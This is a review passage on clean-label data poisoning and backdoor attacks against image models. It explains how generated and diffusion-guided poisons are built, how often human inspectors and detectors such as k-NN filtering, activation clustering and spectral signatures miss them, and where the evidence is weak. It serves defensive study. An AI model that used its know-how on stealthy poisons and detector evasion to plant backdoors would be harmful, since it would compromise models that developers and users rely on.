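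Faisal and Jhuma (2025), in *VagueGAN*, train a discriminator to tell real pictures from generated ones, but the model they poison is an image generator. In 30% of the training steps, a separate network alters the input picture, changing pixel values by at most about 10 out of 255. They say that the altered pictures pass the discriminator. But they label these pictures "real" during training, so the discriminator learns to accept them, and passing it is weak evidence that they look natural. The text also says that the altering network's loss encourages the discriminator to classify poisons as real, but the sign in the printed formula has the opposite effect.

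The rest of the evidence is weak too. Faisal and Jhuma say they trained on a single picture, although another section of the paper lists two standard datasets. When they pasted a small square on the input, the output in that area changed by 0.0236 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 3 out of 255. Their generator takes a picture as input, so an unpoisoned generator might also reproduce some of the square, but they don't report testing one. A detector that flagged the most unusual 10% of samples found 10.5% of the poisons, about what flagging at random would find. They also claim that poisoned outputs often look better than clean ones, which would make people less suspicious, but they rely on a few example pictures and had no participants judge the outputs.

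*CLPA* (Zhao and Lao, 2022) trains a generator to produce images like the ordinary photographs that every classifier sometimes gets wrong. These photographs have correct labels and have not been tampered with, but their features are misleading. Zhao and Lao call them "natural poisoned data". The generated poisons are meant to lower overall accuracy, and Zhao and Lao say they look plausible to people.

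### Diffusion models instead of a discriminator

Newer attacks mostly generate pictures with a *diffusion model*, which has no discriminator. It learns to remove noise from real pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, steer this process towards pictures that make good poisons. At step $t$, the model looks at the partly noisy picture $x_t$ and estimates the noise in it, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Removing that noise would leave a clean picture $\hat x_0$. The attacker calculates a loss $\ell$ on this picture and adjusts the estimate:

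$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(\hat x_0)$$

Because the model subtracts the estimated noise, the adjustment moves the picture towards a lower loss. The number $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. Souri and colleagues use one loss that keeps the picture in the class named by its label and another that measures how well the picture's gradient matches the attacker's, as in *Witches' Brew*. They give the second loss a very low strength so that it doesn't spoil the picture or move it into the target's class.

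The result serves as a base instance, which the attacker then alters with an existing attack, within the usual budget. The attacker keeps the poisons that best match the desired gradient. Unlike earlier attacks, this method is not limited to starting from whatever photographs are available. The table compares it with gradient matching that starts from ordinary photographs, for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

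| Training set | Poisons | Largest change to a pixel value | Gradient matching | With guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 16 out of 255 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 16 out of 255 | 20% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8 out of 255 | 0% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 8 out of 255 | 10% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 16 out of 255 | 20% | 80% |

Each rate is an average over only ten pairs of target and poison class, so its standard error can be as high as 16 percentage points. But the advantage appears in every row, and the method also raised the success rate of a hidden-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisons, from 29% with *Sleeper Agent* to 48%. Some of the gain may come from making more poisons than necessary and discarding the worst, since Souri and colleagues don't report applying the same selection to ordinary photographs.

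Diffusion-made bases also helped overlap-based attacks. On a six-layer network, they raised the success rate of feature collision with 200 poisons from 10% to 30%, and that of the bullseye polytope from 20% to 60%. The generated bases take on some of the target's appearance. Generated birds, for example, have colours similar to the target's but are still recognisable as birds. This resembles the faint overlay in the Poison Frogs attack, except that the shared colours are part of a coherent picture.

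The evidence on appearance is better than for the earlier generators. Annotators named the class of the generated bases correctly 96.8% of the time, against 93% for natural CIFAR-10 pictures. Guidance towards the labelled class may have made the generated pictures slightly easier to classify. These results suggest that the bases' labels are plausible, but the annotators didn't see the final poisons and weren't asked to look for tampering.

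The method requires the attacker to have a diffusion model trained on much the same data as the victim's network. *CBV* (2026), a clean-label backdoor attack on models that handle images and text, passes each picture through a diffusion model only once. This takes 28.7 seconds per picture, compared with 185 to 218 seconds for five other attacks.

Researchers often judge such poisons by *structural similarity*, a score that is 1 for identical pictures. *CBV* reports about 0.71 between poisons and originals. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which generates pictures with a diffusion model and then makes collisions from them within a budget of 8 out of 255, reports about 0.90. The higher score doesn't establish that the second set looks more natural, because it measures only how close a picture is to its original. A diffusion model can completely change a photograph's background and still produce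 a convincing picture, and an inspector who has never seen the original can't notice the change.

The attacker may also poison the generator and let the victim generate training data with it. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), a diffusion model produces pictures that match the request but contain a hidden trigger, and a classifier trained on them acquires the backdoor. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) includes a similar attack with a magenta patch, and suggests that people who inspect the pictures may not become suspicious because the labels are correct. But the patch itself could still be obvious.

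*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) leaves every training picture unaltered and changes some of the labels instead. A network trained on a generator's output selects which training pictures to relabel, and the same generator later adds the trigger to test pictures.

### Does fooling a discriminator mean fooling a person?

A discriminator and a person who inspects training data can each miss what the other finds, because they have different tasks. The discriminator learns to separate one generator's output from real pictures, using any regularity in the pixels. A person usually checks whether the label fits and whether anything looks odd. A discriminator might pick up changes that people can't see, since the classifiers of Fowl and colleagues learned from such changes. But in pGAN, an automatic filter accepted digits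 that a person would call mislabelled.

A discriminator's failure also means less if the discriminator is weak, and a small network or one whose training stopped early is easy to fool. In pGAN, the discriminator shouldn't fail completely, because the poisons are meant to differ from real samples. Muñoz-González and colleagues expect its accuracy to stay above 50%. Chen and colleagues don't report their discriminator's accuracy.

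Smutny (2025), in *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators*, tested discriminators as detectors. He trained one for each MNIST digit, on 1,000 clean images of that digit, and used its score to decide whether a new image showed the same digit. Most of them gave their own digit higher scores than most other digits. But the discriminator for fours scored ones and nines higher than real fours, so it would have accepted a nine labelled "4", which most people would spot at once. *DeepPoison* added features of nines to fours, so a high discriminator score would be especially weak evidence that its poisons look natural to people.

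Smutny also tested correctly labelled digits with added perturbations. Without calibration, the discriminators struggled to detect perturbations smaller than 0.1, which is about 25 out of 255 if he measured them as a fraction of the pixel range. That is well above the limits of 8 and 16 used in most of the attacks on photographs. When he set the threshold at the average score of clean images, the discriminators detected every perturbed image at a size of 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. This threshold would also flag about half of clean images if the scores are roughly symmetric. Smutny accepts false alarms because a person can review the flagged images, and he recommends discriminators only as a first check alongside other defences.

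## Do people notice the poisoned samples?

Smutny relies on a person to review what his detectors flag, but many poisoning papers assume that this person would see nothing wrong. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) found that very few inventors of attacks had tested their pictures on people. Most papers print examples, and some add a score for how closely a poisoned picture resembles its original. Examples are the weakest evidence, because the researchers choose them and readers already know which picture is the altered one.

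### Similarity scores

*Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) expresses the mean squared change in the pixel values (MSE) in decibels, and a higher number means a smaller change:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio does not depend on where the changes are. Raising every value in a 32 by 32 picture by 8 makes it slightly brighter, while changing only a 4 by 4 block in one corner by 64 adds a visible square, yet both give 30.1 decibels.

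*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small windows and averages the results. A small trigger affects only a few windows, so it barely lowers the average. Liu and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.953 for a small black-and-white square and 0.957 for a standard kind of adversarial noise. But in their tests of such changes, people noticed patches 89% of the time on average and adversarial noise 49% of the time.

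LPIPS (*learned perceptual image patch similarity*) measures how far apart two pictures are in a trained network's feature space, so 0 means identical. Feature collision moves a picture in such a space while barely changing its appearance, so LPIPS may exaggerate how visible the change is. The collided pictures in *The Alignment Illusion* scored 0.22 to 0.23, almost twice the highest average that Liu and colleagues found for any attack, yet annotators flagged fewer than 1% of them. This comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different networks to compute the score.

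All three scores can also rank the same two attacks in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues tested an Instagram filter and a square patch as backdoor triggers. The filter scored worse on PSNR (12.6 against 19.0), SSIM (0.72 against 0.87) and LPIPS (0.083 against 0.072). Yet participants who couldn't see the original flagged only 33% to 39% of the filtered pictures, but about 99% of those with the square. The filter changes the whole picture, but the result still looks like an ordinary photograph.

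### Two tests with briefed participants

The most recent test on people is in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, which covers the use of generated pictures to enlarge small datasets. The attack, InvLBA, adds the trigger to a diffusion model's internal representation of a picture partway through denoising, and the remaining steps make the trigger less visible. The researchers told 20 people about the typical characteristics of triggers, then asked them to pick the poisoned picture from groups of five, using 200 groups from each of three datasets. Participants picked the wrong picture 80.78% of the time on CIFAR-10, 80.43% on ten ImageNet classes and 79.45% on pictures of cars, compared with the 80% expected from guessing.

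If every participant judged every group, there were 4,000 judgements per dataset. With independent judgements, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{4000}}\approx0.0063$$

or about 0.6 percentage points, and all three results lie within 1.3 standard errors of 80%. But the judgements aren't independent, because the same 20 people made all of them and some may be better at the task than others. If their true failure rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would double to about 1.3. Even then, the test rules out a large effect. If one poison in ten had been obvious to everyone, the failure rate would have been 72%.

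People who aren't trying also fail 80% of the time, and the paper doesn't report showing participants an easily visible trigger to check whether they were paying attention. Inattention is a risk in such studies. Liu and colleagues first recruited workers through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. These workers called about half of all pairs different, whether the two pictures were identical or had nothing in common, so an attack tested on them would have seemed invisible. The InvLBA paper also points out that generated pictures contain flaws that make triggers harder to identify, so the result may not apply to poisons made from photographs.

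The paper reports following the protocol in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), although the task was different. WaNet's trigger is a slight, smooth warp of the picture that adds nothing to it. Nguyen and Tran made a warped copy of each of 25 pictures of traffic signs. They explained the attack to 40 people, then asked them whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine.

The participants flagged 61.4% of the warped signs but only 17.4% of the genuine ones. Some warped signs were noticeable because a round sign wasn't quite round or a straight edge curved slightly. Nguyen and Tran consider the 38.6% of warped signs that were accepted as genuine to be "not far away" from the 50% expected from guessing. But someone who guesses would flag warped and genuine signs equally often, so the paper's own figures contradict its claim that people can't detect the warped pictures.

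The test does show that WaNet is much harder to notice than earlier triggers. For each of four older methods, participants mistook at most 8.7% of the altered pictures for genuine ones, which is also good evidence that they were paying attention.

*Megatron* (2024), a clean-label backdoor attack, showed volunteers each poison next to its original and asked them to choose the malicious one. For about half of the poisons, fewer than 48% of the answers were correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some poisons in the other half could have been easy to pick out. Volunteers may also have seen that two pictures differed without knowing which was the original. But they also rated how alike the two pictures looked, and more than half of the poisons scored above 4.9 out of 5.

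### Studies in which people did notice

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test, recreating 20 attacks on six datasets. Half of the attacks were backdoors and half targeted already trained networks. The researchers collected 30,369 answers, mostly from computer science students. Some participants saw each altered picture next to its original, others had three clean pictures from the same dataset for reference, and a third group had no reference.

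| What participants could compare with | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | WaNet pictures flagged | Rank correlation of LPIPS with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 28.5% | 0.78 |
| Three other clean pictures | 62.2% | 12.5% | 17.8% | 0.64 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 32.6% | 0.59 |

People caught more altered pictures when they had no clean pictures for reference than when they had three. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that unfamiliarity with a dataset doesn't make people easier to fool. But without the reference pictures, false alarms rose by 11 percentage points, while detections rose by less than 6. Participants were more suspicious of clean and altered pictures alike, and they were worse at telling them apart.

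The last column suggests that similarity scores work best when people can see the original. Even without the original, the correlation was 0.75 or higher for attacks that spread noise over the whole picture. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of the same kind of noise than for comparing noise with a patch or a filter.

WaNet's changes were much harder to spot in this study than in its inventors' test. With three clean pictures for reference, participants flagged 17.8% of the warped pictures, hardly more than the 12.5% of clean ones. Nguyen and Tran had told their participants how the attack works, which probably explains much of the difference, because people who know to look for bent edges can find changes that others miss. Their test also used only traffic signs, which may have contributed.

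Several benchmarks in this field limit pixel changes to 8 out of 255, but people can often see changes of that size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged photographs of birds with and without adversarial noise. They recognised more than 80% of the altered pictures at a limit of 8 and a majority at 4, but did poorly at 1 and 2. They had seen examples beforehand, and each photograph appeared in five versions, so they could compare one version with another. Four of every five pictures were altered, so a habit of answering "altered" would also have raised the detection rate.

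The collided pictures in *The Alignment Illusion*, which were meant to corrupt the training of an image generator, had the same budget of 8. Three annotators looked at each of 120 pairs containing one collided picture, and flagged 0.83% of the collided pictures, or one in 120, as anomalous. The test was blind, and the annotators also had to say which picture in each pair they preferred. The paper calls this evidence direct but limited. The change may have been less visible than the noise on the birds, but the task probably mattered too. People who have just learned what noise looks like will notice more than people who are comparing two pictures for quality.

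### Professional labellers

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran the test closest to a real audit. They recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The labellers had to decide whether each picture was clean and matched its label. Each of the 16 attacks had its own set of pictures, which three people checked.

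The labellers caught about nine in ten poisons with wrong labels, but missed more than 86% of those with correct labels. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures, so they were only slightly more likely to flag a correctly labelled poison than a clean picture.

The five clean-label attacks were the label-consistent backdoor of Turner and colleagues, the hidden trigger of Saha and colleagues, and three versions of Narcissus. Liu and colleagues had also tested the hidden trigger, as one of three noise-based backdoors, and their participants noticed 70% to 80% of the pictures from that group. The two results differ too much to ignore, even though both are averages over several attacks and neither gives a rate for the hidden trigger alone.

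The difference in tasks may be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues showed only 20 pictures or pairs at a time and asked whether they looked suspicious or different. Zeng and colleagues also asked about labels, and their labellers went through a thousand pictures, most of them clean. People who find little wrong for a long time may stop looking closely.

The studies also used different pictures, which can affect what people notice. Liu and colleagues found that noise stands out against a plain background, such as a blue sky or a white wall, and is easier to miss in a busy photograph. Small patches are harder to notice in larger pictures. Even untampered pictures can look suspicious when they are small. With no reference picture for comparison, participants flagged 48.8% of the clean pictures in one dataset of digits on coloured backgrounds, but fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs.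 Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny, and say the effect of resolution still needs study.

### Finding fifty poisons among fifty thousand

In all of these tests, participants looked at pictures that the researchers had put in front of them. A developer with a large dataset usually checks only a sample. If 50 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned and an inspector looks at 300 random ones, the probability that the sample contains no poison is about

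$$\left(1-\frac{300}{50{,}000}\right)^{50}\approx0.74$$

The check has a 74% chance of including no poisoned pictures, in which case it misses them all, however visible they are. The inspector would have to look at about 2,900 pictures to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned picture.

This assumes that the inspector recognises every poison. If each one has only a 14% chance of raising suspicion, roughly the rate for the professional labellers, the inspector would have to check about 21,000 pictures for a 95% chance of flagging at least one. That would take 19 hours at the speed of the median participant in Liu and colleagues' test without originals, who took 66 seconds for 20 pictures. The inspector would flag about three poisons on average, along with 1,900 clean pictures if the false alarm rate also matched the labellers', and would still have to tell the poisons from the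 clean pictures.

Poisons are much easier to find when the inspector knows where to look. If the inspector learns that all 50 poisons are among the 5,000 images labeled "frog", a random check of 300 of those images has less than a 5% chance of missing every poison. An inspector who also knew the target photograph could look for traces of it, such as the faint overlay in the Poison Frogs attack. None of these studies tested people who had this information.

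### What a convincing test would measure

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, offer the most detailed guidance, although they deal with adversarial examples rather than poisons. They screen out people with poor colour vision, check that participants understand the task and remain attentive, and calculate beforehand how many people they need. In their own study, 346 participants rated real and altered pictures by how modified they looked. None of the six attacks tested, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, was imperceptible.

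They also require researchers to say how large a difference still counts as imperceptible. A test may find no significant difference only because it has too few participants, so the researchers have to show that any difference is smaller than this tolerance. For InvLBA, a reasonable tolerance might be 2 percentage points, which means the true failure rate must be at least 78%. The pictures of cars had the lowest rate. With a standard error of 0.6 points, their 95% lower bound is 78.4%, and the attack passes. With the more cautious standard error of 1.3 points, the bound falls to 77.3%, and 20 participants are too few to tell whether the attack passes.

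A convincing test of whether people notice poisoned pictures would report how often they flag clean pictures as well as poisoned ones, and would include some obvious tampering to check that participants are trying. It would ask separately whether the label fits and whether someone has altered the picture. Most of the pictures should be clean, and participants shouldn't see a poisoned picture's original unless a real inspector would have it. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), a paper on adding logos to the training data of image generators, meets some of these conditions. Evaluators judged 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures one at a time, as if deciding whether to train a model on them, and the researchers repeated the procedure with crudely pasted logos.

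Many claims that poisoning is invisible are not backed by a test with people, including those for *DeepPoison*, *VagueGAN* and Poison Frogs. Zeng and colleagues included Poison Frogs in their automatic tests but not in their test with people.

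## Are samples that people miss also missed by automatic detectors?

A poisoned frog image made by feature collision works only if it lies close to an aeroplane image in feature space, and therefore away from the other frog images. People can't see this in the picture, but a program that computes the image's features can detect it.

The attacker can't avoid this by making a better collision. Suppose that, in feature space, the poison is 3 units from the target aeroplane and the nearest real frog is 10 units from the target. The poison must then be at least 7 units from every real frog. Any other aeroplane within 3 units of the target is at most 6 units from the poison, so it is closer to the poison than any real frog is. Moving the poison closer to the target strengthens the attack but also makes the poison more unusual for its label.

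### A vote among neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* uses this conflict to filter training data. For each training sample, the defender finds the $k$ closest samples in feature space. If the sample's label isn't the most common one among them, the defender removes the sample before training.

Suppose $k=7$ and the nearest neighbours of a poisoned frog image are six pictures labelled "aeroplane" and one labelled "frog". The filter removes the image because most of its neighbours have a different label. It keeps an ordinary frog image whose seven nearest neighbours are all labelled "frog".

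The vote can go wrong if $k$ is too small, because poisons made for the same target are also neighbours of one another. Suppose there are five poison frogs around one aeroplane. With $k=7$, each may have the other four among its nearest neighbours, so "frog" wins by four votes to three and all five poisons stay. With $k=11$, the same four poisons are outvoted by seven aeroplanes. In general, each of $n$ poisons gets at most $n-1$ votes from the others, so the poisons are outvoted if $k$ is larger than $2n$ and the remaining neighbours are mostly aeroplanes.

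The defender doesn't know $n$ but can choose a large $k$ to be safe. In tests with the convex polytope attack, every attack failed once $k$ exceeded the number of pictures in a class. The paper recommends a $k$ of one to two times the class size. With a much larger $k$, the neighbours of an ordinary frog picture include whole classes of other pictures, and the filter starts to remove clean samples. Accuracy on clean test pictures dropped sharply when $k$ exceeded four times the class size.

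A large $k$ doesn't help if the target's class has too few pictures to outvote the poisons. When that class had less than about 70% as many pictures as the other classes, the filter stopped fewer attacks. Duplicating its pictures until the classes were equal in size restored almost all of the filter's effect.

The filter found almost every poison from both attacks. For feature collision, the researchers made 16 sets of fifty poisons, and each set had caused the intended mistake without a defence. With $k=5000$, the filter found 799 of the 800 poisons and removed only 0.6% of the clean pictures. None of these attacks worked afterwards. For the convex polytope attack, it found all 510 poisons and removed 4.3% of the clean pictures.

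A simpler filter, which removes the samples farthest from the average features of their class, found only 395 of the 800 collision poisons. It removed 1% of each class, or about fifty frogs, so it could have found all fifty poisons only if every one had been farther from the average than every real frog. Some real frogs are far from the average without being among the wrong neighbours, because they still have other frogs around them.

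The collision test favoured the defender, who computed the features with a network trained on the clean version of the same dataset. A developer who adds new pictures to a trusted collection could have such a network, but one who collects everything from the web wouldn't. The network had also been trained on the clean pictures themselves, so it probably grouped them more neatly by class. In the convex polytope test, the clean pictures were new to the network, which may partly explain why the filter removed more of them.

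The convex polytope test is better evidence in another respect, because the attacker had no access to the parameters of the victim's network. The poisons were still in unusual positions in that network's feature space, at least in the attacks that succeeded.

The defender should also run the filter before training on the suspect data. When the attack with fifty frogs succeeds on a fully trainable network, training moves the target in among the frogs in feature space. The poisons could then be surrounded by frogs in that new space, and the filter's vote would let them through.

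Neighbours of another class indicate feature overlap, which not every poisoning attack creates. The gradient-matching poisons of Geiping and colleagues had features distributed like those of clean pictures, so a vote among neighbours would be unlikely to reject them. The Deep k-NN paper warns that its filter may be less effective against attacks that don't create this overlap.

### Two groups under one label

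Other detectors look at each label separately and rely on latent separability between the poisoned and clean samples with that label.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains why a backdoor might produce such groups. In a mislabelled backdoor attack, the network classifies a real frog as a frog because of its frog features, but it classifies an aeroplane with the trigger as a frog because of the trigger, so the two images produce different activations even though they get the same label.

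In *activation clustering*, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the activations of its last hidden layer for each label. The defender then reduces each label's activations to fewer dimensions and splits them into two clusters with *k-means*, which tries to minimise the squared distances between samples and their cluster centres.

This always yields two clusters, even from clean data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore needs a way to decide whether the division means anything. One common measure is the *silhouette score*. If $a$ is a sample's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the other cluster, its score is

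$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A sample with $a=2$ and $b=8$ scores 0.75, which indicates a clear division, while one with $a=5$ and $b=6$ scores only 0.17. The defender averages the scores and treats a high average as a sign of poisoning.

Even clearly separate poisons can escape if there are too few of them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisons' share of the pictures with one label, and $D$ the distance between their average features and those of the clean pictures. Splitting the poisons from the rest reduces the average squared distance by

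$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$$

With 50 poisons among 5,000 pictures labelled "frog" and $D=10$, separating the poisons reduces the average squared distance by 0.99. If the real frogs also fall into a green half and a brown half whose averages are only 3 units apart, splitting the frogs by colour reduces it by 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25. k-means therefore splits by colour and spreads the poisons over both clusters. With 500 poisons, separating them reduces the average squared distance by 9, so k-means separates them from the clean frogs.

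*Spectral signatures* depend on the same quantity but give every sample its own score. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) writes the score as

$$s_j=(h_j-\bar h)^{\top}v_1$$

Here $h_j$ is the feature vector of sample $j$, $\bar h$ is the average feature vector for its label, and $v_1$ is the direction in which the features with that label vary most. The defender finds $v_1$ with singular value decomposition and flags the samples with extreme scores. *SCRUB-FL* flags scores far above the average, but the sign of $v_1$ is arbitrary, so the poisons could just as easily have very low scores. Using the square or the absolute value of the score avoids this problem.

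The method works if the poisons determine the direction of greatest variation, $v_1$. They add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ to the variance in the direction that separates them from the clean samples. Suppose that clean frogs have a variance of 1 in that direction and 4 in the direction in which they vary most. Fifty poisons raise the variance in the separating direction to only 1.99, so $v_1$ still follows a natural difference between frogs. Five hundred raise it to 10, which is enough to turn $v_1$ towards the poisons.

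*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that its method can detect and remove poisons in CIFAR-10, but that the same statistics can't when applied to raw pixels. This result supports the idea that detectors can find poisons whose pixels look ordinary. Training amplifies whatever the network uses to choose a label, and a trigger has to be a strong signal to override the image's real content.

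After the researchers replied to the NeurIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer was still concerned that they hadn't tested whether unusual clean samples would mislead the detection method. Those samples cause most of the problems when poisons are rare.

Researchers still use spectral signatures, including for models that process code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that attacks on such models could succeed every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned. An attacker may therefore have little reason to add enough poisoned samples to form a large group.

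Detection can also fail because the trigger is weak, which makes $D$ small. In the *Overview*'s example of a CIFAR-10 backdoor whose trigger is a single pixel, the features of poisoned and clean samples don't separate well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a similar problem with accidental backdoors, which are patterns that act as triggers although no attacker planted them. Its silhouette scores for clean sets overlapped with those for sets that included triggered pictures, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores. But these patterns probably exploit features that the network learned from ordinary pictures, so they are harder to detect than most planted triggers.

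Clustering and nearest-neighbour voting can give different results for the same poison. A compact group of correctly labelled frogs with a trigger may be clearly separate from the other frogs but have no aeroplanes nearby. Clustering could find this group, while a vote with a large $k$ would probably miss it. The reverse may hold for a convex polytope attack, because its poisons lie near the target's class but possibly on different sides of the target, so they needn't form one cluster.

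### Most flagged samples are clean

A detector can find nearly all the poisons and still produce a list that consists almost entirely of clean samples. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, and that a detector flags 90% of the poisons and 5% of the clean samples. It flags 45 poisons and about 2,498 clean samples, so only

$$\frac{45}{45+2{,}498}\approx1.8\%$$

of the flagged samples are poisoned. The detector has still made the search much easier, because a random sample has only a 0.1% chance of being poisoned. But for half of the flagged samples to be poisons, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

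The Deep k-NN filter did better than this example. Its false alarm rate for feature collision was low, but it still removed about 300 clean pictures for every 50 poisons. In the convex polytope test, which used 500 pictures, it removed about 21 clean pictures along with the five poisons.

If the defender deletes every flagged sample, about 5% of the clean data in the example is lost, which may be acceptable if the data are plentiful. The five undetected poisons remain in the training set. If the detector tends to flag rare kinds of clean pictures, deletion also removes a larger share of those than of common ones.

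Checking the flagged samples by hand is a much worse option. If the reviewers recognised 14% of the correctly labelled poisons, roughly the rate for the professional labellers, they would confirm about six of the 45. They would return the other 39 to the training data because nothing looked wrong. Turner and colleagues expected the same to happen with their own poisons.

A defender also can't tell from the number of flagged samples whether an attack has taken place. With no poisons, the detector would flag 2,500 samples on average, with a standard deviation of about 49 if its errors were independent. The fifty poisons raise the expected total by only about 43. The defender would need other evidence, such as many flagged samples close to the same aeroplane.

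### Ten attacks measured in three ways

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of the traces that backdoors leave in images and in networks. They tested ten attacks on four image datasets, with most attacks run at two poisoning rates on each dataset, for a total of 76 configurations.

Here, a *footprint* means a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour. In input space, it is the change the trigger makes to the picture, measured with scores such as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. In feature space, it is the separation between clean and triggered samples. In parameter space, it is how much the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive parts of the network.

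The table gives the average footprints of six of the attacks. Each number is a percentile among the configurations on the same dataset, written as a fraction from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest).

| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch with wrong labels | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack, a small reduction in colour detail | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
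| Adap-Patch, designed to reduce latent separability | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus, with correct labels | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond, with correct labels and control of training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

No attack had the smallest footprint in all three spaces. BppAttack changed the picture least, Adap-Patch had the smallest footprint in feature space, and Grond had the smallest in parameter space. Grond was also the most balanced across the three, but was still at about the 42nd percentile in its worst space.

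Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations to see whether a small footprint in one space predicts a small one in another. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the configurations in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Within each dataset, the correlation averaged −0.09 between input-space and feature-space measures, compared with 0.69 among input-space measures and 0.61 among feature-space measures.

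The correlation of −0.09 is less precise than it looks because the 76 configurations come from only ten attacks. When the researchers combined the datasets and accounted for this, they obtained a correlation of −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.24. This interval allows for a moderate relationship in either direction, but it excludes a positive correlation strong enough to let someone judge a poison's features from the size of its pixel changes.

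Input footprints also don't measure what people notice, because similarity scores can misrank how noticeable attacks are. But people do often miss WaNet's warp, and when Tajalli and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the warped images still formed a fairly distinct group in feature space (silhouette score 0.38). A person checking the training data could still notice WaNet's wrong labels.

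The results for correctly labelled poisons are more worrying. Narcissus and Grond both had smaller feature footprints than the patch, WaNet and BppAttack. With 150 poisons in CIFAR-10, Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time, and its poisons had a silhouette score of −0.007, which means they didn't form a separate group. With 2,500 poisons, half of the class, the score rose to 0.49.

Narcissus has a large input footprint partly because its trigger is stronger at test time than in the poisoned training samples. On CIFAR-10, the trigger changed pixel values by up to about 48 out of 255 in test pictures but only 16 in the poisons. Someone inspecting the training data sees only the weaker version, so a high score for the trigger doesn't mean that the poisoned samples are easy to notice.

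The feature measurements have limits too. Tajalli and colleagues calculated the silhouette scores after compressing the features into two dimensions with t-SNE, a visualization method that doesn't preserve distances. For a related measure, they found that the rankings of the CIFAR-10 attacks from the compressed and original features had a correlation of only 0.52. Most of the measurements also require knowing the trigger or which samples are poisoned, so a defender who doesn't know either can miss a poison with a large footprint in the features.

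The study tested ten defences on two of the datasets. Attacks with a small footprint tended to evade the defences that look for that kind of footprint. For example, attacks with a small footprint in feature space tended to evade feature detectors. No single measure predicted the results of all the defences. The study covers only backdoors, so it gives no direct evidence about collisions with one chosen photograph.

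### Failed attacks can look stealthy

An attack can be hard to detect because the attacker has hidden the backdoor well, or because the network hasn't learned it. Suppose a network ignores the trigger and still recognises a triggered aeroplane by its wings. The picture then has almost the same features as it had without the trigger, so the measured shift in features is close to zero and the attack appears stealthy, even though it has failed to create a backdoor.

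BppAttack on TinyImageNet shows how large this effect can be. Reducing the poisoned share of the data from 5% to 0.3% cut the attack's success rate from 98.4% to 4.7%, and one measure of the feature shift from 1.36 to 0.049. The trigger was the same, but with less poisoned data the network had hardly learned to respond to it.

Retraining can produce the same effect by chance. When Tajalli and colleagues repeated the WaNet attack on CIFAR-10 with different random starting points, its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two runs with weaker backdoors left smaller footprints.

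They therefore repeated the comparison without the 15 configurations that succeeded less than 60% of the time, and again without the 25 that succeeded less than 80% of the time. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints in their respective spaces. At the stricter limit, only one configuration of Adap-Patch and one of Grond remained, so the researchers trained each 14 more times. Adap-Patch's silhouette score was between 0.02 and 0.20 in all 15 runs, while the lowest score among 28 networks with other backdoors was 0.37. Adap-Patch's success rate never fell below 71.5%.

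So some attacks do work with little latent separability. But the smallest feature footprints came with lower success rates. Adap-Patch on TinyImageNet had the smallest footprint of all 76 configurations and succeeded only 41.6% of the time. There was almost no such trade-off in input space, where BppAttack barely changed the pictures and still succeeded nearly every time.

### Examining the network instead of the samples

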